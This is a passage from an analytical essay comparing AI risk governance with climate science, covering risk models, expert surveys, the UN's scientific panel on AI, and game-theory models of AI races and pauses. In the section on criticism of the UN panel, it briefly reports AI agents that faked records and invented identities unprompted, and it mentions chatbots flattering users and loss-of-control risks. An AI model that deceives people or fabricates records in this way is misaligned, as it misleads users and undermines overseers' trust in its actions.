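Charney's group could express its causal model as a well-known number divided by a disputed one. Modellers of AI risk have not agreed on what their equation should look like. Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals. One estimates how often people will attempt a particular attack, how likely they are to complete each step, and how much damage they will do. Experts then judge how far a model's benchmark scores should raise each estimate. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link, to estimate whether a threat has crossed a threshold for action, such as pausing deployment. Jackson and colleagues include researchers behind both proposals, so their paper is not a neutral survey, though they are frank about what neither proposal can do.

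Most current models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. This assumption can greatly change the estimated risk. If an attack has four steps and the attacker has an even chance at each, it succeeds about 6 per cent of the time when the steps are independent, but 50 per cent when the same skill decides all four. Modellers could estimate the correlations between parameters instead, but they have little data, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten.

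The deeper difficulty is accounting for human behaviour. Charney's group could set aside how much fuel people would burn and still answer a useful question. An assessment of AI-assisted cyberattacks can't set behaviour aside, because defenders fix flaws, attackers change tactics, and both adopt new models. Cybersecurity specialists can at least build on a shared catalogue of attackers' methods, but Jackson and colleagues found no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control.

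No one can yet check these models against results either. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several different models side by side, as climate scientists do. This would show which conclusions depend on which assumptions, but not which model to trust. Weather forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well, whereas several untested AI risk models could agree because they share the same error.

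Forecasts of what AI can do have been tested more than forecasts of harm, and many have been too low. Several systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. That is a reason to take fast progress seriously, but it is little evidence of whether the same experts can predict harm.

The evidence is better for some of the cumulative risks, because the effects have started and statisticians can look for them. The UN panel cites American data showing that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15 per cent in occupations exposed to AI, relative to others. But Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Economists studying these effects are roughly where climate scientists were in 1990, because they have a possible signal but other causes might also explain it.

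There is much less evidence on the discrete risks. The UN panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of the danger. The panel does not cover military uses of AI, which most resemble the traditional subject of arms control, because the General Assembly limited it to civilian matters.

### How far the experts agree

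Researchers often ask experts when data are scarce. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

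For each of the 24 listed risks that fell within their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, then that they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for four of the five risks that the experts rated most severe.

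| Risk | Current practices continue (95% interval) | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Under current practices, the experts' average estimate was 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The intervals show how far the average might move with a different sample of experts, not how uncertain the risks are. Individual answers varied far more, and they varied most on the probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against adding the risks together, because the catastrophes could overlap.

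The definition of catastrophe is also a problem. At the roughly $10 million per life that American regulators use, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Two experts who both answered "20 per cent" may therefore have been thinking of very different events.

The survey's participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The survey is good evidence that people who study these risks take them seriously, but weak evidence that the true probability is near 20 per cent.

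The experts did not agree on priorities either. When they were asked to pick their three greatest concerns from the 24 risks, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. That is only about twice the 12.5 per cent that each risk would have received if the experts had picked at random.

Charney's range also rested on expert judgement, but his group was estimating a single physical quantity with models it could inspect, and even its lowest estimate was a substantial warming. AI experts are judging many harms, several of them without precedent. More discussion would resolve some of their disagreement, such as over what counts as a catastrophe, but probably not all of it.

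Part of the trouble may be that nobody has organised the discussion. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes producing evidence, reviewing it and forming a consensus about it. AI researchers produce plenty of evidence, and NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence. Bommasani, writing before the UN panel existed, found no established process for forming a consensus and proposed that NeurIPS create one, borrowing from the IPCC. He did not expect researchers to agree on everything and wanted the process to record disagreement openly. This suggests that a panel need not wait for consensus, although no procedure can make up for missing data.

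### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The UN panel, following Bengio and colleagues, calls this the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues stress that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

One conclusion is that governments should wait. Afina and Lewis leaned this way in 2023, citing the lack of hard evidence of an existential risk as a reason against a nuclear-style regime. The case for waiting is strongest when a measure would be burdensome and hard to reverse, and when better evidence is likely to arrive before the harm does. An international licensing system designed for the wrong danger could last for decades, protect companies already in the market and use up the political support needed for a better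 one.

Others argue that uncertainty is itself a reason to act. In the United Nations (2026) press release that accompanied the panel's report, Guterres said that "the cost of waiting is rising", and Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Bengio's statement is true, but it is a weaker reason to act than it seems, because science can rarely give such a guarantee about any new technology. The better argument is that if AI could cause harm quickly and irreversibly, there might not be enough evidence to convince everyone until a disaster had happened.

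Climate scientists faced the same problem in 1979. Charney and colleagues thought the oceans could absorb enough heat to delay visible warming by several decades, by which time a large change would already be unavoidable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw their study, wrote in its foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

But evidence about AI goes out of date faster than evidence about the climate. The physics of the atmosphere stays the same, so an estimate from 1979 was still useful forty years later, and each new measurement added to the old ones. AI researchers get results in months rather than decades, but much of what they learn concerns models that developers will soon replace. Waiting a year would bring a great deal of new evidence about AI, but quite possibly leave governments no better informed about the newest systems. This weakens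 the case for waiting more than any finding in the expert surveys does.

This does not mean that governments should adopt the most drastic measures available. Duties to report serious incidents, access for independent testers, and monitoring of what models do after release make sense on either view, because they produce evidence as well as protection. They are also fairly easy to drop if they turn out to be unnecessary. The 1992 climate convention was a similar step, since it made countries report their emissions before any binding cuts. Starting that way was reasonable for a harm that builds up over decades, but it would be much less adequate for loss of control, where the first unmistakable evidence could come too late for a second agreement.

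## How an assessment panel produces findings that governments accept

Governments are more likely to act on an assessment panel's findings if they help to shape them, but others may suspect that politicians chose the wording. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke sees this as the central dilemma for any such body. Heavy government involvement can damage the panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policy. The IPCC addresses this by giving governments most of their influence at the beginning and end of each report and leaving scientists to assess the evidence.

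### The IPCC's procedure

Each report begins with scoping, in which experts draft an outline and the member governments approve it. Because governments have agreed on the questions, they can't easily dismiss the answers as irrelevant. But every government has its own concerns, and the outlines have become very broad. In the last full round, two of the main reports ran to more than 2,000 pages and another to more than 3,000, as Al Khourdajie (2025) notes in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*.

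Governments and other organisations nominate authors, and the panel's Bureau, a group of experts whom governments elect, chooses among them. According to Bommasani, the Bureau considers geography, gender, institution and discipline as well as expertise. A government that receives an unwelcome finding will therefore often have its own nationals among the authors. On a narrow subject, though, the best-qualified candidate may lose out to someone who improves the balance among authors.

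The authors write a first draft for outside experts to review and a second for experts and governments. Review editors check that the authors have dealt properly with the comments, which can number in the tens of thousands. This process catches mistakes and lets critics object before publication. It also takes years of volunteers' time, and they are falling behind the published research. Al Khourdajie reports an estimate that the first IPCC assessment cited 60 per cent of the climate studies in a major index and the sixth only about 15 per cent. Some of that fall may be because authors have become more selective, but the risk of missing something important has grown.

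IPCC authors use two graded scales throughout to express uncertainty. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and combines the strength of the evidence with how far experts agree. Likelihood attaches a probability to an outcome, so that "likely" means at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. The scales make agreement easier because authors who doubt a finding can argue for a lower grade instead of fighting to delete it. Bommasani adds that a report may describe rival interpretations. But a grade can look more rigorous than the judgement behind it. When the InterAcademy Council, a body representing national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010, it found that authors had expressed high confidence in some statements with little supporting evidence.

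Finally, government delegates must reach consensus on each sentence of the Summary for Policymakers. Authors attend to keep the summary consistent with the much longer chapters, which governments accept without editing them line by line. A government will find it awkward to disown a sentence its own delegates approved. But a determined delegation can hold up wording it dislikes, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

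### Whether approval makes reports too cautious or too alarming

Critics have accused the IPCC of both faults. The clearest evidence that approval weakens a summary comes from 2014, when governments approving the summary on cutting emissions removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income. The information remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

Scientists can be overcautious even without pressure from governments. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level projections left out a possible acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because the panel found too little published research to quantify it. The top of the projected range was therefore not the worst case.

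The panel's best-known overstatement of climate risk dates from the same year. One chapter gave 2035 as a date by which the Himalayan glaciers could disappear, but no sound research supported the claim. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the authors left it in. The claim never appeared in the Summary for Policymakers, so line-by-line approval didn't cause the mistake and gave governments no chance to catch it.

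On this evidence, approval is more likely to make a summary too cautious than too alarming. Each sentence needs everyone's consent, so one persistent objector may be enough to get it weakened. But a panel without an approval step may still be cautious. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no such step, yet its co-chair Maria Ressa told a UN press conference in July 2026 that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center". She called their preliminary report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A co-chair has an obvious interest in having her report's warnings taken seriously, but the mechanism she describes also produced the sea-level projections.

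### The same steps in two AI bodies

Countries at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. Governments can advise on the text but cannot vote on it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) states that the chair and the other independent experts had full discretion over its content.

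The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal mandate. In the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states gave its 40 experts three-year terms and allowed no more than two to share a nationality or an employer. The experts must produce a yearly summary report that, like the IPCC's, does not prescribe policy, and may add shorter thematic briefs. The panel released its first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, in September with a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* reports that there were more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places. Three UN bodies reviewed them before he recommended a list to the General Assembly.

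| Step | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governments approve an outline | Chair and writers decide | Panel chooses topics within a civilian mandate |
| Authors | Governments and organisations nominate, Bureau selects | Independent experts under a chair | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints |
| Disagreement | Graded language, rival interpretations | Chair and writers decide how to present it | Members may record dissent but cannot veto |
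| Government approval | Line by line, for the summary | None | None |

The panel had to invent most of its working methods, which its other co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, described to the General Assembly in June (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members divided themselves into seven working groups by subject and could read any other group's drafts or attend its meetings. Volunteers from each group formed an editorial group that handled urgent decisions. At the end, every member read the whole text and could either sign off or have their disagreement recorded in it, and none chose to dissent.

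Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. The panel had no equivalent of the IPCC's successive rounds of outside review, though Bengio said it might set up a way to consult experts and other interested people in future. Outside review matters more for a panel of 40 than for one with hundreds of authors, because 40 people covering everything from agriculture to loss of control will include only a few specialists on each subject.

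### How governments chose independence

Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries when UN members were designing the panel. His side wanted governments to give the panel some guidance on administration and governance, and to have more say in nominating experts. He says richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for governments to influence the panel. This is one side's account, but the reasons for its position are easy to see. Ressa told the General Assembly that developing countries know what it means to depend on systems they did not build and cannot inspect. A panel of independent experts could look to them like another institution run by people from the countries that own the technology.

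Both sides agreed to keep technology companies at a distance. They also wanted UN agencies, which compete with one another for money and mandates, to provide only administrative help. But governments could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not specify who would write the rules of procedure. At the IPCC, member governments decide those rules, but the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules themselves and then administer them.

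*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) had suggested a compromise during the negotiations. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, none of them working for industry or government, would write the yearly report. A council of 40 member states would then approve it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Any state on the council could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the text would also require a two-thirds majority.

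If all 40 states voted, an amendment would need the support of 27, so no single government could delete a finding. At the IPCC, a government can try to do so by withholding consensus. Voting also suits a yearly report better than seeking unanimity would. But it would give governments more power over the wording of findings than they have at the IPCC, because a two-thirds majority could overrule the experts. IPCC authors can insist that a summary stay consistent with their chapters.

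The General Assembly left out the council and gave governments no vote on the report. Governments keep some indirect influence, because they appoint the members and the panel depends on voluntary contributions. In a review at the Assembly session that opens in 2027, they may also decide whether the panel's terms of reference continue. The prospect of that review gives the panel some reason to avoid antagonising governments, even if none of them can edit its text.

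This independence leaves the panel with uncertain political support, above all from the United States. The founding resolution passed by consensus in August 2025, but a US representative later objected to the panel and to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen its members. According to the Inquirer, she said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. A vote on the text probably would not have changed this. American delegates approved IPCC summaries for decades, yet the United States announced its withdrawal from that panel. Approval binds a government to a finding only while its leaders care what the panel thinks of them, so it probably does more to win over hesitant governments than hostile ones.

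### Criticism of the UN panel

Oweke doubts that the panel can stay independent of the industry when four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The European Union raised a similar concern at the June briefing. Ressa replied that members disclose conflicts of interest continually rather than once, and that the panel strictly limits who may attend its meetings or see its documents. United Nations policy, as Guterres had earlier told the panel, is that members serve independently of any government, company or institution, including the UN.

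In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that general assurances of independence are not enough. The panel's report names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions, and members' declarations of interest are not public. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture. The IPCC keeps its authors' declarations confidential too, but it has a standing committee to examine them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to have a similar committee that can make members withdraw from particular decisions.

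*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), a September investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties could create a conflict without changing any finding, and the panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident, released four days before the investigation, was unflattering to OpenAI. But readers can't judge how serious a conflict is while the details of interests and funding remain private.

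Tucker and colleagues also think that the report gives too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, and too little to the harms of existing systems. They ask the panel to explain how it ranks topics and to grade its confidence as the IPCC does. Both changes would be useful whether or not their complaint about priorities is right. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a subject is prominent because the evidence is strong or because an influential member cares about it.

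Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out the people who set their objectives. He traces how the wording changed through earlier definitions, starting with the OECD's in 2019, which referred to "human-defined objectives". He argues that when the report describes chatbots as having developed a habit of flattering users, it hides the role of the companies that trained them and chose to release them. The IPCC, by contrast, states year after year that human activity causes global warming.

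The panel does acknowledge human choices. Its report calls design and deployment decisions the primary drivers of harm, a line Salvaggio quotes with approval, and Bengio told reporters in July that AI "is developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". Still, Salvaggio has a point about the panel's habit of leaving out who acted. The announcement of its September brief includes the phrase "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" but not who overlooked them.

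He goes too far when he treats deceptive behaviour as something developers engineered. During the July incidents, agents faked records and invented identities although nobody had asked them to. A company can be responsible for behaviour it did not intend, just as the owner of a chemical plant is responsible for a leak. The phrase "human activity" is also a weaker model of accountability than he suggests, because it doesn't identify a company or country.

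### Evidence that companies keep private

The IPCC works mainly from published research, and much of the data behind it comes from instruments that independent scientists run. Exxon's scientists privately forecast global warming in the 1970s and 1980s, but outside researchers could reach the same conclusions without seeing Exxon's files. An AI panel is in a weaker position because, as Ressa noted in July, outsiders see only what developers choose to share.

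The General Assembly asked the UN panel to synthesise existing research and gave it no power to demand anything from a company. The International AI Safety Report is in much the same position. Bommasani notes that it does not restrict itself to peer-reviewed work. Its writers judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how openly it discusses its methods, limitations and opposing views. They can therefore use a company's technical report soon after it appears, but they cannot check the results against records the company has not released. Tucker and colleagues consider the UN panel's report inconsistent because it criticises developers' testing of their own products but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.

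Excluding industry employees would reduce conflicts of interest but make this problem worse, since they know things nobody else does. Morse and colleagues would keep them off the main committee, allow up to three in each working group, and set up an industry advisory council that would meet at least three times a year. They hope companies would share more if the meetings were regular. Some might, though a company would still have good reason to withhold a result that could delay a product or help a competitor.

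Ressa argued that independent evaluators and official statisticians should have access to usage data in a form that protects privacy. The panel can't grant itself that access, so governments would have to require it by law. But the government with the most leverage over the leading developers has refused to cede any authority to the panel.

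## Why states cooperate or defect over weapons, emissions and AI

A government can accept all of a scientific panel's findings about a danger and still leave others to deal with it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to explain when a government will act. Modellers invent the payoffs, so the models cannot predict what the United States or China will do, but they can show what would have to change for an agreement to hold.

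### Emissions and the advantage of staying outside

A stable climate is a public good, meaning that it benefits even those who did nothing to protect it. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) studies treaties that provide such goods. No world government can enforce these treaties, so they have to be self-enforcing. A treaty is stable only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

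Suppose ten identical states must each decide whether to cut emissions. Cutting costs a state 2.5 and gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each receives 10, pays 2.5 and ends up 7.5 better off. But whatever the others do, a state does better by not cutting, because it saves 2.5 and loses only 1.

A treaty lets its members decide jointly, and they will cut emissions only if they gain as a group. If each member's cut costs that member 2.5 and benefits every member by 1, two members would each lose 0.5 by cutting and so won't act, while three would each gain 0.5 and so will.

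| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (neither acts) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9 |

If one of the three members leaves, the other two stop cutting and the state that left loses its gain of 0.5, so all three stay. A fourth state has no reason to join, since it gets 3 without cutting and would get only 1.5 as a member. Larger coalitions are unstable because any member can leave knowing that the rest will still gain by continuing to cut. The only stable coalition that acts therefore has three members. It produces a total gain of 22.5, compared with 75 if every state acted, and 21 of that 22.5 goes to the seven states that cut nothing.

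In this model, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. If the cost rises to 9.5, all ten states will join, because the other nine would stop cooperating if any one of them left. But each state gains only 0.5. Barrett concluded that a treaty can keep nearly every country as a member only when there is little to gain from it.

The limit of three countries depends on a model's assumptions. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) surveys models of climate agreements and reports the same limit in a rather different model, but he also finds that coalitions can be larger when countries invest in green technology and choose how long their agreement will last. Real countries also differ in size, and a large one keeps more of the benefit of its own emissions cuts.

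Governments can also change the payoffs. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, threatened countries outside it with trade sanctions. In the ten-state example, any penalty above 1.5 would stop a state from leaving the full coalition, provided the others were willing to impose it. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable penalty for staying out. Ozone depletion was also an easier problem to solve. According to Barrett, industrial countries gained so much from a ban that each would have wanted one even if nobody else had acted.

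Barrett reached much the same result when he assumed that every state complies with the treaties it signs. The problem was therefore that too few states had a reason to join, and better inspection of members would not have solved it.

### Arms and the fear of being the only one to stop

States worry more about the other side cheating when they limit their own weapons. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how the measures a state takes to protect itself often make others less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended. Two states can end up arming against each other even when both are content with the status quo.

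The table gives one state's payoffs in a race between two, and the rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If the rival shows restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when *p* is at least two thirds. A state that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or show restraint will race, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

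Jervis calls this a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit has reason to do the same. The remedy is reassurance, which inspection can provide by raising each side's confidence above two thirds. Jervis also suggests dividing a large bargain into small steps so that neither side loses much if the other cheats.

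If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint, whatever the probability *p* that the rival holds back. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 4 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gains by cheating.

Verification can still help if it exposes cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose a state caught racing in secret ends up in an ordinary race, worth 2. If the chance of being caught in time is *q*, cheating is worth 5 − 3*q*. This falls below 4 once *q* exceeds one third, so inspectors don't have to catch every cheat.

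Repeated dealings also help states cooperate. Barrett shows that two states can always sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while larger groups often cannot. A single wronged state loses nothing by retaliating, but a large group gives up a great deal if all its members punish one defector by ceasing to cooperate. This is one reason why two superpowers could limit their missiles while nearly two hundred countries struggled to limit emissions. But the threat of retaliation works only if the game continues, and a state that expects to win a race permanently need not fear it.

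Whether states cooperate also depends heavily on how vulnerable their leaders feel, because this affects how risky restraint seems. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

### Whether the winner of an AI race is safe

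*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. The formula leaves out disasters that hurt both sides, so the conclusion largely follows from this definition. The definition is reasonable for military uses of AI such as breaking into a rival's networks or analysing intelligence, where most of the harm falls on the other side.

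It is much less reasonable for superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind a race also show why it would be so dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing towards it raises the risk of a great-power war as well as loss of control. The paper concludes that the problem is trust, as in the Stag Hunt. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also considers mutual restraint the rational choice for both countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, an American research organisation, starts from the more pessimistic Prisoner's Dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that adding cumulative shared risks to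 the race could create conditions for cooperation.

The disagreement is about whether the winner would be safe. In the second race above, a safe winner gets 5. Suppose instead that the winner loses control of its system with probability *r*, and that its payoff is then −5. Racing alone is worth 5 − 10*r* on average, while a mutual pause is worth 4. Neither state therefore gains by breaking the pause once the risk exceeds 10 per cent. If leaders think that losing control would be far worse than coming second, a smaller risk is enough to remove the gain.

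*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses even when the other races. Between these thresholds, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust.

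Pausing looks rather attractive in the model because states that pause can still go on to win safely. Under a real moratorium, nobody might win. Roussel and colleagues also suggest that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, but they rely heavily on American polls and the AI summits of 2023 and 2024, which are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

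Greater danger doesn't always make cooperation easier. Jervis points out that if a mutual race is the worst outcome for both sides, they may be playing Chicken, in which each tries to convince the other that it will never back down. A government might then exaggerate its willingness to take risks. A state that races alone has a reason to stop only if racing alone also endangers it.

No one has a reliable estimate of *r*, so an assessment panel has a strategic role as well as a scientific one. A finding that both governments believed could move them from a prisoner's dilemma to a Stag Hunt, but if only one believed it, that government could end up exercising restraint alone.

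### How rivals come to cut corners

States may also take too little care even when they know the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how much safety to give up for speed. Each team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely a disaster is.

In a hypothetical race between two teams that each consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and whose capability and precautions vary over the same range, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. With five such teams, it rises to 80 per cent. With two teams that mind losing only half as much, it falls to zero. Companies feel similar pressure from competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports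 that this is why employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition wanted an international framework.

If both teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. The teams in this calculation, however, have no agreement whose compliance inspectors could check. Where there is such an agreement, inspections can make restraint possible by showing each side that the other is complying. Inspectors might do best to confirm compliance while revealing as little as possible about how good each side's models are.

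Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a state that is very hostile and not far behind its rival will gamble on a risky technology to get ahead, so the shared danger falls if it catches up. A trailing state holds back until it draws level if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if it is too weak to have much chance of winning. Export controls that keep a hostile rival slightly behind could therefore create more danger than a wide lead or a tie would. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can tempt states to use riskier versions, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

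In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to what their opponent had done before. This is some evidence for the worry that laggards will take more risks, though governments may not behave like participants in an experiment.

### Keeping a pause stable

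If both sides agree to pause, each needs enough time to respond when the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how that time could shrink. In its example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme could move faster the later it began. If the follower began one after two years, it would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

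Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less warning. Gan finds that by month 18.9 the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. These dates depend on assumed payoffs, so the direction of the effects is more credible than the exact months. Even so, the result is a problem for Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Because the agreement breaks down as computing power grows, limits on new chips would delay the breakdown.

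Another approach is to threaten states that cheat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that major powers may soon deter one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power avoids attacking because the other could destroy it in return. States already have the means of sabotage, such as cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are analysing this situation and not advocating attacks.

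MAIM lowers the payoff that a state expects from racing alone, which was 5 in the earlier example. Its main attraction is that it could work even without a treaty. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes deterrence as a promising alternative to racing but identifies serious limits. Sabotage could escalate into a war, and it would probably slow AI progress without stopping it for good. If developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, and the paper argues that this would be dangerously unstable.

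Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would also have to decide when to sabotage a rival's AI project. A nuclear attack is obvious, but AI improves gradually inside data centres that also do ordinary work. A state might strike a harmless project or wait too long to strike a dangerous one. Shared inspections would make both errors less likely, so MAIM would work better alongside an agreement than as a substitute for one.

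*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that states publicly agree to punish a defector by more than it gained. A state that cheated and built superintelligence might be too powerful to punish, so the paper makes the unusual suggestion that the agreement also include instructions for the future AI on how to remedy the cheating. This would work only if the AI were disposed to follow them. Punishment by other states makes more sense while a project is still unfinished, though by Barrett's test the states that made the threat must still want to carry it out.

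### Other risks from AI

Governments have more of a common interest in preventing biological attacks, because hardly any state would gain from a terrorist's success. But the least careful developer may determine everyone's safety. If nine countries keep dangerous models closed and a tenth releases one, an attacker can use that model. Each country's effort is therefore worth much more if all the others make theirs, whereas in Barrett's example every contribution counts equally. This resembles a Stag Hunt with a potentially large number of players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries in 2020, although few could have trained a frontier model.

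Everyday cybercrime is partly a public-good problem, because anyone who fixes a flaw in widely used software also protects its other users. But a country gains so much from protecting its own hospitals and banks that it will often act alone, as industrial countries would have done to protect the ozone layer. Governments also have strong reasons to deal with job losses at home, though some may fear that a tax on automation would drive business abroad. Damage to public information is closer to a prisoner's dilemma when a state spreads forgeries in a rival's country and suffers little itself.

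When the risk is concentration of power, the government that expects to win also expects to be safe. If it believes it can dominate all the others and control the AI system that lets it do so, it has little reason to stop. The other governments have strong reasons to object, but only a rival that could catch up or interfere has much bargaining power.

One frontier model can pose several of these risks at once. A government may want to restrain it for fear of losing control and also want to build it before other states do, for military use. Officials in the same government can therefore reasonably disagree about which game describes their situation.

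### The Baruch Plan and the problem of a frozen lead

So far, both sides have valued a mutual pause equally. Suppose instead that it is worth 4 to the leader but only 1 to the follower, because pausing would leave the follower permanently behind. If racing alone is worth 3 and racing together 2, the follower will race even if it fully trusts the leader to pause. Better verification won't change its decision, because it objects to the terms of the pause.

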